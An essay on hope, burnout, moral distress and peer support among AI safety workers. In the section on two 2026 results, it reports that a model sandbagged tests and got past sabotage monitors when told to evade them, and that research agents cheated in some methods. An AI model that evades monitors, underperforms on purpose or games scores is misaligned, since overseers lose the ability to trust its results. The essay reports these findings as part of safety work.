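These correlations may exist partly because acting makes people hopeful. When researchers tried to raise hope in experiments, engagement rose by only 0.08 standard deviations on average, and messages that society could solve the problem had almost no effect. In-depth programmes raised engagement by 0.49, but that figure comes from two studies without control groups. Once Geiger and colleagues left out one outlier, the methods that raised hope most were not the ones that raised engagement most. Hope may therefore be a by-product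 of whatever moved people to act, and a team would probably gain more from finding a useful next task than from an inspiring talk.

Only one of the 46 studies was about climate activists. Most of the others were surveys of students or the general public, who have to decide whether to get involved at all. AI safety workers are already involved and have to decide whether to continue.

Ojala's distinction transfers well as a description, but it doesn't separate good plans from bad ones. By her measure, a researcher who is hopeful because they trust a company to delay a dangerous release has constructive hope, whether or not the company would delay it.

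### Active hope

Joanna Macy, a Buddhist scholar and activist, and Chris Johnstone, a resilience specialist, define "active hope" as a practice, "something we do rather than have" (quoted in *The hope wheel*). It has three parts: looking clearly at the situation, deciding which way you would like it to go, and taking a step in that direction. None of them requires thinking that success is likely. Macy and other colleagues had earlier developed a style of group workshop, the Work That Reconnects, in the 1970s. Participants begin with gratitude, name their painful feelings, look for new perspectives and choose something to do.

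Researchers have hardly tested any of this. According to *No one talks about it*, practitioners who studied Macy's workshops found that people could leave with a renewed commitment to act and stronger connections to others. The 2024 conference paper *Active Hope* explored participants' own experiences. In Mind & Life's 2026 podcast episode *Systems Change The Work That Reconnects*, the host described academic research on the workshops as "only just getting going". An earlier review, *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety*, found only two studies evaluating any treatment for eco-anxiety, and neither was about Macy's workshops.

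A person can try the three steps alone without waiting for a trial, because they take only half an hour. A staff workshop needs more caution, because naming painful feelings in front of colleagues creates the same privacy problem as debriefing.

The evidence for taking action with others is slightly better, although it can't prove causation either. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* found that action was associated with more hope, social connection and wellbeing after six months. Climate distress rose over the same period, while general psychological distress fell. People who start working on AI safety may likewise become more upset about AI but feel better overall.

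### What sustains climate scientists

Calabria and Marks describe 16 interviews in which climate scientists drew hope from new technology, humanity's ability to adapt, growing public awareness (especially among the young), and a belief that awareness leads to change. An analysis of scientists' letters about their feelings distinguished "logic-based" hope, which pointed to specific improvements, from "wishful" hope, a desire for change with no idea of how it might happen. Scientists who wrote a second time expressed less logic-based hope than before. A drawback of basing hope on evidence is that it will fade when the evidence is bad.

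Some of the scientists had concluded that humanity had lost the fight to stop climate change, and one of them spoke of "inner peace". It isn't clear whether this was acceptance or resignation. Another scientist found that a break from the news let her return to fighting for "everything we can still save".

Climate scientists can take hope from limited progress, because two degrees of warming is better than three and they can nearly always prevent some harm. This consolation transfers only partly to AI safety, since a person who expects AI either to go well or to kill everyone sees no middle ground. But many of the harms that AI safety workers try to prevent do come in degrees, including cyberattacks, fraud and accidents with autonomous systems. Delaying a dangerous model by a year may also be worthwhile, even if nobody knows the eventual outcome.

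### Two results that point different ways

Climate scientists also agree on what to measure. They can compare this year's emissions and temperatures with last year's, and everyone can see when a year was bad. AI safety has tests for particular faults, such as deceiving users, but no agreed measure of how close anyone is to making much more capable systems safe. Two results from August and September 2026 show the problem.

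In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The agents proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to two days. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For the seven behaviours on which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

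The comparison with humans flatters the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea and no chance to revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The paper's original title called the fixes reliable and didn't limit them to well-characterized failures. The newer title is fairer, because the agents could improve only what somebody had already learned to measure. (A researcher may also struggle to feel cheered by agents that cost about $4 an hour when the humans were getting $150.)

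The second result came with the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, was less useful for monitoring. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors, and that OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

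Better behaviour is good news to the extent that the tests would catch bad behaviour, and weaker monitoring makes that less certain. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, partly by reading the agents' chains of thought. If later agents reveal less in their reasoning, their research will be harder to trust.

Nobody can combine these results into one score. By the end of September, a careful reader might be more hopeful about fixing known faults and less hopeful about discovering unknown ones. Keeping these two hopes separate is more accurate than judging whether the field is succeeding overall, and it is probably easier to live with.

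Good news can also be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe how automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had made the next system safe, and people would become more hopeful even though the danger had increased.

People can still find a goal in bad news. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy its design and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged its chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable. Companies may refuse to adopt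 such a standard, but a policy researcher can start drafting one now.

### Working when success looks unlikely

Rodriguez copes with poor odds by thinking about the possible futures in which effort matters. Her effort makes no difference if humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, or if AI was never dangerous. She lets herself feel sad about the futures she can't change and acts as if she is in one she can change. Greenberg agrees that hope doesn't need high odds, and says that anyone certain of doom is overconfident.

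As a way of choosing actions, this is sound. If a project makes no difference in some futures, those futures give no reason for or against it. But it's easy to slip from working for the good cases to expecting them. A plan might need governments to agree, a new technique to work and dangerous AI to arrive late. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or under 3%.

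A researcher who accepts each assumption because their work would only matter if it were true may spend years on a plan that needs three such assumptions to hold, and neglect a plan that needs only one. A good safeguard is to list the assumptions and multiply their probabilities before starting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on April Fools' Day 2022, but its pessimism was sincere. In the post, he warned against piling up convenient assumptions. He thought humanity's survival was so unlikely that people should stop motivating themselves with the prospect of it and instead try to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by how much they improved the log odds of survival.

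The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds adds one point. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds

log₂[(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.01 / 0.99)] = 1.01 points,

while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06. The scale therefore lets someone who expects to lose feel that a small improvement is worth a lot. It could mislead a funder, though, because both improvements save the same number of lives on average.

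The post offered people already sure of defeat a goal they could still reach, but others could easily take it to mean that a leading figure had given up. Jeffrey Ladish was replying to the post when he advised playing towards the few draws that could still win. A person preparing to lose well may stop looking for them. That June, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed much of the underlying pessimism in a response to a longer list of Yudkowsky's arguments.

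Yudkowsky himself went on to campaign, calling in *Time* magazine in 2023 for a worldwide halt to the largest training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, and that governments could still prevent this by stopping its development. He remained deeply pessimistic about making such AI safe, but he was now pursuing a different route to survival, which looks like what Snyder calls re-goaling.

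*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* more bluntly advises people to stop doing work they rationally believe is too unlikely to help. This treats feelings of hopelessness as information, and it can save someone from spending years on a project that won't succeed. But people may make this judgement in their worst week. They can also leave a project without leaving the field, and the decision depends on what they would do next. A project with a 2% chance of helping may be worth continuing if the alternative has a 0.5% chance, but not if the alternative has a 10% chance.

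According to the same post, burnout in AI safety usually comes from a lack of hope, not from overwork. Greenberg's figures don't fit this claim well. About twice as many respondents picked burnout as picked hopelessness or depression, so at most about half of those who picked burnout can also have picked hopelessness or depression.

Its other suggestions include picturing success for one to three minutes a day and spending more time with hopeful people. These may lift a person's mood, but they can also raise their estimate of the chance of success without any new evidence, so it's better to write the estimate down before trying them. Choosing a project partly because the daily work is enjoyable seems safer, because enjoying the work needn't change the estimate.

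Sometimes people can only wait, as when a bill has gone to a vote. Laranjeira, Marujo and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting ecological hope as an antidote for eco-emotions and earth-related mental syndromes*, cite the view that even passive hope can sustain people in a crisis that would otherwise overwhelm them. Passive hope does little harm during a week when no decision is due, but it's a poor basis for renewing a grant.

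### A quarterly review

Teams can protect their judgement by writing down what they expect before they know the results. No trial has tested the following procedure in AI safety, but it takes little effort.

1. Set goals that people can finish within a quarter. A team can finish "test the monitor on 200 transcripts", but it can't finish "make AI safe".
2. When something fails, write down within a week what you expected, what happened, and what another team should do differently.
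3. Fix a date each quarter for reviewing how the project is supposed to reduce harm, and decide in advance which result would change the plan.
4. Ask someone outside the project, who gains nothing from its success, to read the results before hearing the team's explanation.

The drawback of the first step is that goals people can finish tend to be easy to count, and a team can meet all of them while its work becomes irrelevant. The third step is meant to detect this problem.

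A hypothetical team of four is building a monitor to catch sabotage by reading a model's chain of thought. The monitor already catches 90% of sabotage by an older model. In July, the team sets two goals: to collect 200 transcripts of sabotage by a new model, and to test the monitor on them. The team agrees to stop relying on the chain of thought alone if the monitor catches less than 70% of the new model's sabotage.

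By October they have met both goals, and the monitor has caught 110 of the 200 cases, or 55%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 48% and 62%, so even the top of the range is below the threshold. One member suggests that the new model is unusual and wants another quarter. A second member wants to disband the team.

The outside reviewer, who works at a university, has spent a day with the transcripts and noticed that 40 of them closely resemble examples the team used to tune the monitor. The monitor caught 38 of those but only 72 of the other 160, or 45%, which is worse than the team thought. She also thinks the member who wants to disband is too gloomy, because many organisations still run the older model and could use the monitor now.

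Next, the team estimates the path to impact. In July, they gave the monitor a 50% chance of working on the next generation of models, a 40% chance that a company would then adopt it, and a 30% chance that it would catch something serious that other checks had missed:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

The team now cuts the first figure to 20%, which brings the total down to 2.4%. They estimate that a monitor that also checks the model's actions, such as the files it changes, has a 35% chance of working. With the other two figures unchanged, that gives a total of 4.2%. These are rough guesses, not as precise as the decimals suggest, but they show which assumption changed and give the team a reason to switch to the second monitor.

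The team decides to spend the next quarter on the combined monitor and to publish the failure, including the problem with the 40 transcripts. They also set a new threshold for January. The review takes half a day. Their estimate is lower than it was in July, but they have two finished goals, a result other teams can use, and a next step.

### Hopeless about the plan, or depressed?

Losing hope in a plan can be a reasonable response to evidence, but depression makes almost any plan look bad, so a depressed person could go through the same review and conclude that every option is pointless. The first two questions below come from *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, and the others cover common features of depression.

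| Question | Suggests doubt about the plan | Suggests depression |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hopelessness spread? | It stays with this project or with AI safety | It covers most plans, including ones unrelated to AI |
| Which came first? | Mood fell after the doubts began | Mood fell first, or the odds had looked poor for years without causing trouble |
| Would a good result help? | Yes, even a small one would | It would hardly register |
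| Can you still enjoy other things? | Mostly | Rarely, for two weeks or more |

The first question needs care with people who expect a catastrophe soon, because their forecast alone may make them feel hopeless about pensions or children. It's more useful to ask them about something AI won't affect, such as dinner with a friend on Saturday. If they look forward to the dinner, they are less likely to be depressed than if they see no point in it.

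The answers can be mixed, because a failing project can set off depression. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* also says that exercise, meditation and medication are unlikely to help when hopelessness is the cause, but it offers no trial to support this. People also can't reliably tell on their own whether the hopelessness or the depression came first. Anyone with several answers in the right-hand column, or a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, should see a doctor without waiting to work that out. Anyone with thoughts of suicide should get help the same day.

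While someone is in treatment, a colleague can run the quarterly review. The person should put off any decision to leave the field until their mood has lifted, unless the job itself is making them ill. If the plan is the problem, it needs to change, and a holiday probably won't be enough. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* describes people who took weeks or months off and had the same problem when they came back.

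## Using community support in a small and closed field

Only someone who knows the field can run a depressed colleague's quarterly review. Such a person is also often easier to confide in, because they already understand the danger from AI. But in a small field, a colleague who offers support may soon be judging a grant application from the person they helped.

### Does support from peers work?

In February 2022, seven environmental scientists who had never met spent two days in New Jersey talking about their feelings with a qualified group therapist. In *'Safe Spaces' and Community Building for Climate Scientists*, Haddaway and Duggan analysed transcripts of nearly 13 hours of discussion and counted 135 direct expressions of negative feelings and 56 of positive ones. People cried, told personal stories and stayed to the end, and several said it had helped. One realised that they feared climate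 change itself less than the prospect of humanity choosing to let it continue.

The study shows that scientists will open up in such a group, but nobody measured their wellbeing before or afterwards, so it doesn't show that they get better. A documentary crew organised and recorded the sessions. Of the 92 scientists invited, 15 responded positively, and the crew picked seven. The researchers acknowledge in The Conversation that they don't know how long the relief lasts.

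Haddaway and Duggan also warn against copying the format among colleagues, since strangers may take risks that people in the same hierarchy would not. The transcripts contained no disagreement, which they consider a possible sign of a cohesive group. Among people who share a frightening forecast, a lack of disagreement could also mean that nobody felt free to question the forecast.

Steentjes and Roberts (2024), in *Raising alarm bells for a struggling sector*, want employers to create spaces at work where climate professionals can share their worries. They also propose bringing in people from outside the profession, which most support schemes don't do. They cite an American report in which professionals who had burned out described feeling very lonely, and a British study in which two thirds of climate academics were thinking of leaving because they felt unsupported. The paper is an opinion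 piece, and loneliness may result from burnout as well as cause it.

The best test of peer support comes from health care. In *Testing an Intervention to Improve Health Care Worker Well-Being* (2024), Meredith, Ahluwalia and colleagues studied Stress First Aid, a programme first developed for the US Navy and Marines. It teaches staff without mental health training to notice and respond to stress in themselves and their peers. The researchers grouped 28 hospitals and community clinics into similar pairs and randomly chose one site from each pair to get the programme. A few staff members at each chosen site took about six hours of training and then taught their colleagues.

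Among the 2,077 workers who answered surveys before and after, the programme made no overall difference. On a distress scale from 0 to 24, workers at the sites that had it did 0.24 points worse than the others, with a 95% interval from 0.31 points better to 0.79 worse. Only about 43% of workers at those sites said they had taken part. If the rest gained nothing, the most favourable end of the interval would mean an average gain for participants of

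0.31 / 0.43 = 0.7 points,

which is still small.

Clinic staff aged 30 or under did improve, by 4.6 points (interval 1.0 to 8.1), but this is weak evidence that the programme would help fellowships whose members are mostly in their twenties. The researchers looked at age groups only after noticing that age was associated with distress, and the result rests on about 100 people, of whom 29 worked at clinics without the programme. In the hospitals, PTSD became slightly more common with the programme than without it. Either result could be due to chance, because the researchers made dozens of comparisons.

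Groups with a trained leader have done better. *Online Well-Being Group Coaching Program for Women Physician Trainees* (2023) reports a trial of 1,017 trainee doctors in which a four-month programme reduced burnout, moral injury (lasting harm from acting against one's own moral beliefs) and impostor feelings. Medical Economics reports a smaller-group version at the University of California, Los Angeles, where one coach met three doctors at a time for six online sessions. Burnout fell by nearly 30%, more than twice the fall with individual coaching.

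The leader may not explain the difference in results. People who join a coaching trial want coaching, whereas Meredith and colleagues counted everyone surveyed at a site, including those who ignored the programme. Still, a fellowship that can pay for only one kind of group has more reason to hire a leader than to train its fellows to look after one another.

### Being understood, getting help and having friends

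There are several kinds of support, and a person can have one but lack another. A colleague who sees at once why a test result is alarming makes you feel understood. A manager who takes a report off your list gives practical help. A friend from the climbing gym may do neither, but gives you the company of someone who likes you and doesn't care about your publications.

The evidence rarely separates one kind of support from another. Lopes Cardozo and her colleagues found that aid workers with more social support had lower odds of depression, but an employer can't tell from that which kind to provide. *Adapting the Stress First Aid Model for Frontline Healthcare Workers during COVID-19* describes earlier research in which support from supervisors reduced the effect of job strain on job satisfaction, while support from coworkers reduced its effect on performance. So a good team may not make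 up for a bad manager. The survey of Sudanese Red Crescent volunteers also suggests that sympathy does little unless it leaves people feeling more capable.

The kinds of support also differ in who can give them. Usually only people in the field can understand a worry about AI without a long explanation. Only someone with authority over the work can move a deadline, but anyone can be a friend. People who get all their support from AI safety colleagues therefore depend on those colleagues more than they need to, and will lose most of that support if they fall out with them.

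It helps to ask people what they are missing before setting up any support. If someone wants a second tester on the project, a listening circle won't meet that need.

### When colleagues are also housemates and referees

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a person can work, eat lunch, live and spend weekends with other people in AI safety. The participant who described the Generator residency likes much of this, because it makes collaboration easier and an unusual career less lonely. But the resident who burned out found it harder to stop working when housemates also worked on AI. Another of the participant's colleagues had picked up the gestures and speech of people around him so thoroughly that someone else could tell who had influenced him.

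Living this closely can spread alarm, because a person hears the same opinion several times and it seems like separate evidence each time. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and doubles the odds for each worried expert. Five experts who reached their views independently would raise the odds to 32 to 9, or 78%. If all five are housemates repeating one forecast, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 9, or 18%. Few people ask their friends where an opinion came from, so they can move a long way towards 78% without learning anything new. The same error can also spread reassurance, as in an office where everyone trusts the employer's safety plan.

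Closeness also makes it risky to admit to trouble. If you tell a housemate that you haven't worked properly for a month, you may also be telling the referee for your next fellowship. They can harm you without betraying your confidence, because they can't forget what you said when someone asks whether you are reliable. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality), a former MIRI researcher explains that she had written little publicly about her time there, largely out of fear. She found it easier after readers responded well to another woman's critical account of a different organisation. Until someone speaks up, a community can believe that it has few problems because nobody mentions them.

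Greenberg's contest over who works hardest also gets worse when competitors live together, because housemates can see whether you took Saturday off, which colleagues in an ordinary job don't know.

### What went wrong in some rationalist groups

An extreme case of such overlap comes from the rationalist community. It grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better and shares many members with AI safety. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, August 2025), Brennan estimates that the community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm. The best known, the Zizians, have been linked to six violent deaths. Another, Leverage Research, began by studying psychology and ended with factions fighting each other through occult rituals.

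Brennan spoke to ten people associated with these and similar groups, as well as people who knew the early community, and describes conditions that recur:

- The group met nearly every need. Leverage researchers lived together, dated and socialised within the group, and relied on it for meals, transport and help in mental health crises, many of which began in its own psychological sessions. Some felt helpless in the outside world after they left.
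- Members spent hours analysing one another. In one group, people held tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant to eat the last chip. Groups with a practical goal, such as writing software, tended to stay healthier.
- Members acted on unusual theories without checking them against outside opinion. Most of the interviewees thought that the beliefs themselves did harm, beyond any manipulation by a leader.
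- The stakes seemed to justify anything. If AI might end humanity, almost any demand on members looked small.
- Many members had nowhere else to go, because they were ill, poor, unemployed or cut off from their families.

Secrecy made it worse at Leverage, where research groups hid their work even from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't correct the rest.

Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners and a family friend. People who distrust outsiders spoke candidly because of that closeness, but Brennan may also see the community more kindly than a stranger would. People also remember a group differently after it collapses. The essay compares healthy groups with harmful ones, but not systematically. Brennan calls the account of the Zizians speculative because the group has no former members to interview.

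One interviewee objected that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, just more interesting to read about. That could be right, but nobody seems to have counted how many such groups form among comparable young people elsewhere, so it is hard to tell whether half a dozen is a high number. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, mostly accepts Brennan's account but puts more weight on the wider technology culture, where founders are supposed to ignore anyone who calls their ideas ridiculous. If he is right, moving out of the group house would solve only part of the problem.

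People also dispute what happened at Leverage. Rowe, its human resources representative, said in reply to an earlier critical post that the psychological sessions were always optional. She also confirmed that its executive director had had long-term relationships with three women employed by Leverage or affiliated organisations. The sessions may well have been optional on paper, but it is hard to refuse one when your housemates, friends and employer all think you need it. Morris says in *Crying Through the Walls*, a hostile account by an outsider, that nobody there had trained in psychology. Laurenson tells the story at length in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* and discloses that one of her main sources is a close friend, so hers is another account from close to the events.

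Most AI safety teams are nothing like these groups, and sharing a flat is not a warning sign in itself, but the same conditions can exist to a lesser degree. A fellowship that provides housing, meals, mentors and a social life also meets nearly all of a fellow's needs, though only for ten weeks. It is more worrying when a fellow then stays in the same house on a grant from someone who lives in the same building.

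### How quarrels differ from those among activists

Activists' close groups have similar problems. The former members of Californian climate groups had valued the community but also described a lot of conflict. A warm group can therefore still have damaging quarrels, and losing such a group may hurt more than losing a less friendly one.

The climate activists were volunteers and could walk out of a meeting without losing their salary. Someone who falls out with the founder of a six-person AI safety organisation may lose a job, a reference and a place to live in the same week. That person has more reason to keep quiet, so a disagreement about research priorities can go on for months before anyone outside hears of it. No study has measured how often this happens in AI safety, but it fits Maslach and Leiter's finding that unresolved conflict turns community from a protection into a risk.

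Brennan thinks five hours of emotional processing can make even the smallest conflict feel profound and impossible to solve. A better method is a one-hour meeting with a mediator whom neither side employs or lives with. The two sides write down what each person will do differently and meet again after two weeks. If the dispute involves harassment or threats, the organisation should investigate instead of mediating.

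### People far from the hubs

These warnings could harm people with the opposite problem. A researcher in a city with no other AI safety workers may have a partner, a football team and good friends, yet nobody who understands why a new model ruined their week. Living far from the Bay Area did not protect makataomu from years of low mood. About a third of Greenberg's respondents picked loneliness or isolation from his list, though they may have lacked friends, colleagues or both.

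A close community can also help someone out of trouble. One of Brennan's interviewees, a member of an early rationalist group house called Benton House, was depressed, lonely and out of work when he entered the community. He became less depressed while learning to program, and now works as a programmer. He also remembers getting out of bed because the future of the universe seemed to depend on it, and says people eventually burn out on that kind of motivation. He gained skills at Benton House that he could use elsewhere, while many Leverage researchers became more dependent the longer they stayed.

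For remote workers, more contact with the field is therefore likely to help, provided it doesn't all go through one person. A funder could pay for two visits a year to an office such as Constellation, and a programme could match people in threes for a fortnightly call. Each trio's members should work for different organisations and not compete for the same grants. A mailing list is cheaper but doesn't give lonely people anyone to talk to. If remote workers only ever meet colleagues in a forum after bad news, the contact will alarm them without making them less lonely.

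### Keeping roles in different hands

In a small field, the same people will sometimes have to fill more than one role. For example, only a few people may be qualified to judge a proposal in interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their answers), and some of them will be the applicant's friends. But an organisation can still separate care, management, funding and friendship where combining them does the most harm.

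| Combined roles | What can go wrong | Minimum safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and coach | Staff hide problems, or reveal something that later counts against them | A provider outside the organisation gives the care |
| Employer and landlord | Someone who loses the job loses their home too | Pay a housing allowance, or guarantee the room for two months after the job ends |
| Funder and close friend or housemate | The applicant can't speak freely, and other applicants suspect favouritism | The funder declares the tie and leaves the decision to someone else |
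| Mentor and only referee | A fellow can't afford to disagree | A second person follows the work and can write a reference |

Each safeguard has a drawback. Newcomers given a housing allowance have to find a room in an expensive city, where they may end up lonelier than in shared accommodation. A fellowship could let people choose between the two. When a funder withdraws from a decision, someone less knowledgeable may make it, so the funder can answer factual questions in writing but should not recommend an outcome.

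An individual can check how much they depend on any one person or organization by listing who employs, funds, houses and treats them, who would write their next reference, and which three people they would call in a crisis. If one name appears three or more times, it's time to find someone else for one of those roles. Care is usually the easiest to move, because a therapist needn't know anyone in AI safety.

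### Running a peer group

The New Jersey sessions were possible because the participants had no power over one another and the leader came from outside. A peer group for AI safety workers should copy both conditions. *No one talks about it* describes a similar effort at Swansea University in 2022. Academics there wanted scientists and engineers to discuss their feelings about the climate, decided that this needed skilled facilitators, and hired artists from outside the university to lead two day-long workshops.

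Shorter meetings are easier to fit around work. According to AMA's *4 lessons Mayo Clinic learned from group meetings to cut burnout*, the clinic's doctors meet in groups of six to ten for an hour twice a month, for six months. A fellowship network could form groups of eight from at least four organisations. At an assumed $200 an hour for the facilitator, 12 meetings would cost $2,400 per group, or $300 per person, an eighth of the price of 12 individual therapy sessions at the same rate. The facilitator should have experience with groups and know when to refer someone to a clinician, but doesn't need a view on AI.

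Before the first meeting, everyone should agree on rules such as these:

- Nobody joins a group with their manager, mentor, funder, partner or housemate.
- Members may repeat what they learned but not who said it or who attended.
- The facilitator keeps no notes on individuals and reports only attendance numbers to whoever pays.
- The facilitator may break confidence if someone's life is in danger, and explains at the start whom they would call.
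- The rules never stop a member from reporting harassment or abuse that they suffered or witnessed.
- Anyone may stay silent, skip a meeting or leave without giving a reason.

Employer confidentiality agreements may also limit what some members can say, so the facilitator should tell people they can describe how work affects them without describing the work.

The group also needs a fixed finishing time and a purpose beyond talking about feelings. In each meeting, two people might describe a difficulty and choose one thing to try before the next meeting. If the facilitator notices that everyone leaves more frightened, the group should stop discussing forecasts. The organisers can measure members' exhaustion and loneliness at the start and end and, if there are too many applicants, compare the results with those of people on the waiting list.

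### Friends who don't share the assumptions

Steentjes and Roberts want climate professionals to meet people from other communities partly because it would improve their ideas. Brennan recommends outsiders more as a safeguard, because a group can always produce four friends who agree with what it believes. To test a belief that everyone around you shares, Brennan suggests asking someone you didn't meet through the group.

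Such friends may know little about AI, so their doubts about a forecast are weak evidence, but they are better placed to judge whether you have changed. A mother may accept that AI is dangerous and still think her son is making a mistake by dropping out of university, and she may be right about both. It helps to ask old friends narrow questions they can answer, such as "Have I become harder to talk to?" or "Would you take this job, on this contract?" An outsider will often immediately see the problem with housing that depends on pleasing the boss.

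Ties outside the field need scheduled time because the job doesn't create them. One evening a week away from AI people is a reasonable minimum in the Bay Area. Old friends tire of hearing about extinction, so keeping those friendships also means asking about their lives.

The participant from the Generator residency is mentoring a project that may provide evidence on how the field affects these relationships. It is running in autumn 2026 through SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors on AI safety research. The plan is to interview AI safety workers and, where possible, their relatives, partners, old friends and former colleagues, and to write a practical guide. The project did not appear to have published any results by early October. People whose families have stopped speaking to them will probably be the hardest to include in the interviews.

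### When a group is isolating someone

Anyone can lose touch with friends for a month after starting an intense job. It's more worrying when someone drops friends because the group disapproves of them, spends hours each day in tense talks about their own failings, or no longer makes decisions without asking one person. It's worse if that person or the group also controls their income or housing.

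Brennan advises against attacking a friend who seems to have joined a cult, or making them defend the group, even though the natural response is to tell them it's a cult. People from Leverage had to justify their employer at every party, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with others who might have helped. It is better to keep inviting the friend to dinner and talk about films, so that they have one relationship in which the group isn't the subject.

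Practical offers can make it possible to leave. A friend can offer a spare room for a month, once and in private, without asking for an explanation. A funder worried about a grantee can offer to pay one member's salary for three months through another organisation, without asking them to accuse anyone. Brennan found that people desperate to help with AI may attach themselves to any project that will accept them, so programme staff can give rejected applicants an honest idea of their chances and treat other careers as respectable.

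If someone is being hurt, is losing touch with reality, or talks about violence or suicide, their friends should call emergency services or a clinician rather than try to handle it within the community. Colleagues who learn of abuse should report it to someone outside the group who has the power to act, even if the group's leader is a friend or a respected researcher.

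## Working inside the industry one worries about

Someone who reports an abusive group leader can usually find an outsider who wants the abuse to stop. A safety researcher at an AI company may instead be troubled by the company's main business, which its owners, its customers and most of its staff want to continue. The researcher can have a good manager and free weekends and still feel part of something wrong.

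### Moral distress and moral injury

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984, in a book about nursing. It means the strain people feel when they know what is right but their institution prevents them from doing it. For example, a tester thinks a model needs two more weeks of tests and tells everyone who could delay the release, but the company releases it on Friday anyway.

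Moral injury is lasting harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. If criminals used the model released on Friday to attack a hospital, the tester might still feel guilty years later, in a different job. Moral injury isn't classed as a mental illness, but in GIJN's *Climate Change Reporting and Mental Health*, the psychiatrist Anthony Feinstein links it to withdrawal, damaged relationships and drinking.

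Researchers measure moral distress and moral injury differently. A common questionnaire on moral distress in health care lists 27 situations, such as having to give care that seems pointless. People rate from 0 to 4 how often each one happens and how much it distresses them. Multiplying the two ratings gives the score for each situation, so one that occurs fairly often (3) and is very distressing (4) adds 12 points to a total that can reach 432. A company could write its own list for safety staff, though nobody has validated one. The Moral Injury Events Scale, first developed for the military, has nine statements about acting against one's values, seeing others do wrong, and feeling betrayed by leaders. A high score shows that such events trouble a person, but not that they have caused lasting harm.

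People can burn out in jobs they consider entirely good. To distinguish burnout from moral distress, the tester can ask whether the trouble would go away if they worked the same hours on a project they approved of. If it would, rest is unlikely to be enough.

However, the two often occur together. *Patterns of Potential Moral Injury in Post-9/11 Combat Veterans and COVID-19 Healthcare Workers* (2022), by Jason Nieuwsma and colleagues, used survey data from 2,099 American health care workers and 618 veterans. Of the health care workers, 50.7% were troubled by other people's immoral acts and 18.2% by having violated their own morals, compared with 46.1% and 24.1% of the veterans. In both groups, people troubled in either way had more symptoms of depression, and the health care workers among them were also more burned out. The data can't show whether the moral distress or the other symptoms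 came first. A company that asked its safety staff only about their own conduct could miss distress about other people's conduct, which was more common in both groups.

Feinstein surveyed 268 climate journalists in 90 countries, who work further from the harm than nurses do. According to GIJN, 48% had moderate to severe symptoms of anxiety, 42% had similar levels of depression, and 22% had prominent symptoms of PTSD. He also found signs of moral injury. About 30% had been directly affected by climate change, such as by losing a home or a relative, so their work can't explain all of these symptoms. Journalists who thought they were influencing the debate had fewer symptoms of depression, but Feinstein warned that the survey wasn't designed to establish causes.

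Moral distress probably fits AI safety work better than moral injury, because the catastrophe people fear most hasn't happened. Calabria and Marks raise a similar question about climate scientists, who are also some distance from the effects of what they do or fail to do. But people at AI companies have already watched their employers do things they consider wrong. After Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, Fortune (2026) quoted an unnamed Google DeepMind researcher who had been proud of "doing AI for good" and now feared that the same work might harm people. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal, wrote in his newsletter, TurnTrout, that watching leaders in AI ethics do nothing had hurt him most. These remarks resemble the two kinds of trouble Nieuwsma and colleagues counted, though neither is a diagnosis.

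### How nuclear weapons scientists dealt with doubt

Nuclear weapons work is the closest precedent. Hugh Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons before he moved to Livermore in the late 1980s to study its weapons scientists. He couldn't enter the secret parts of the laboratory, so he got to know its staff in the town, at church and in their homes. Many had thought about the moral questions he expected them to avoid, and had concluded that deterrence justified their work.

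*Nuclear Rites* argues that the weapons laboratory taught newcomers which feelings about the bomb were reasonable, just as the peace movement taught its members to be afraid. It rejects the popular explanation that weapons scientists were simply in denial. Successful tests gave designers a sense of mastery and also made newcomers full members of the community. The same process could happen at an AI company, where new employees learn from colleagues how much worry is normal.

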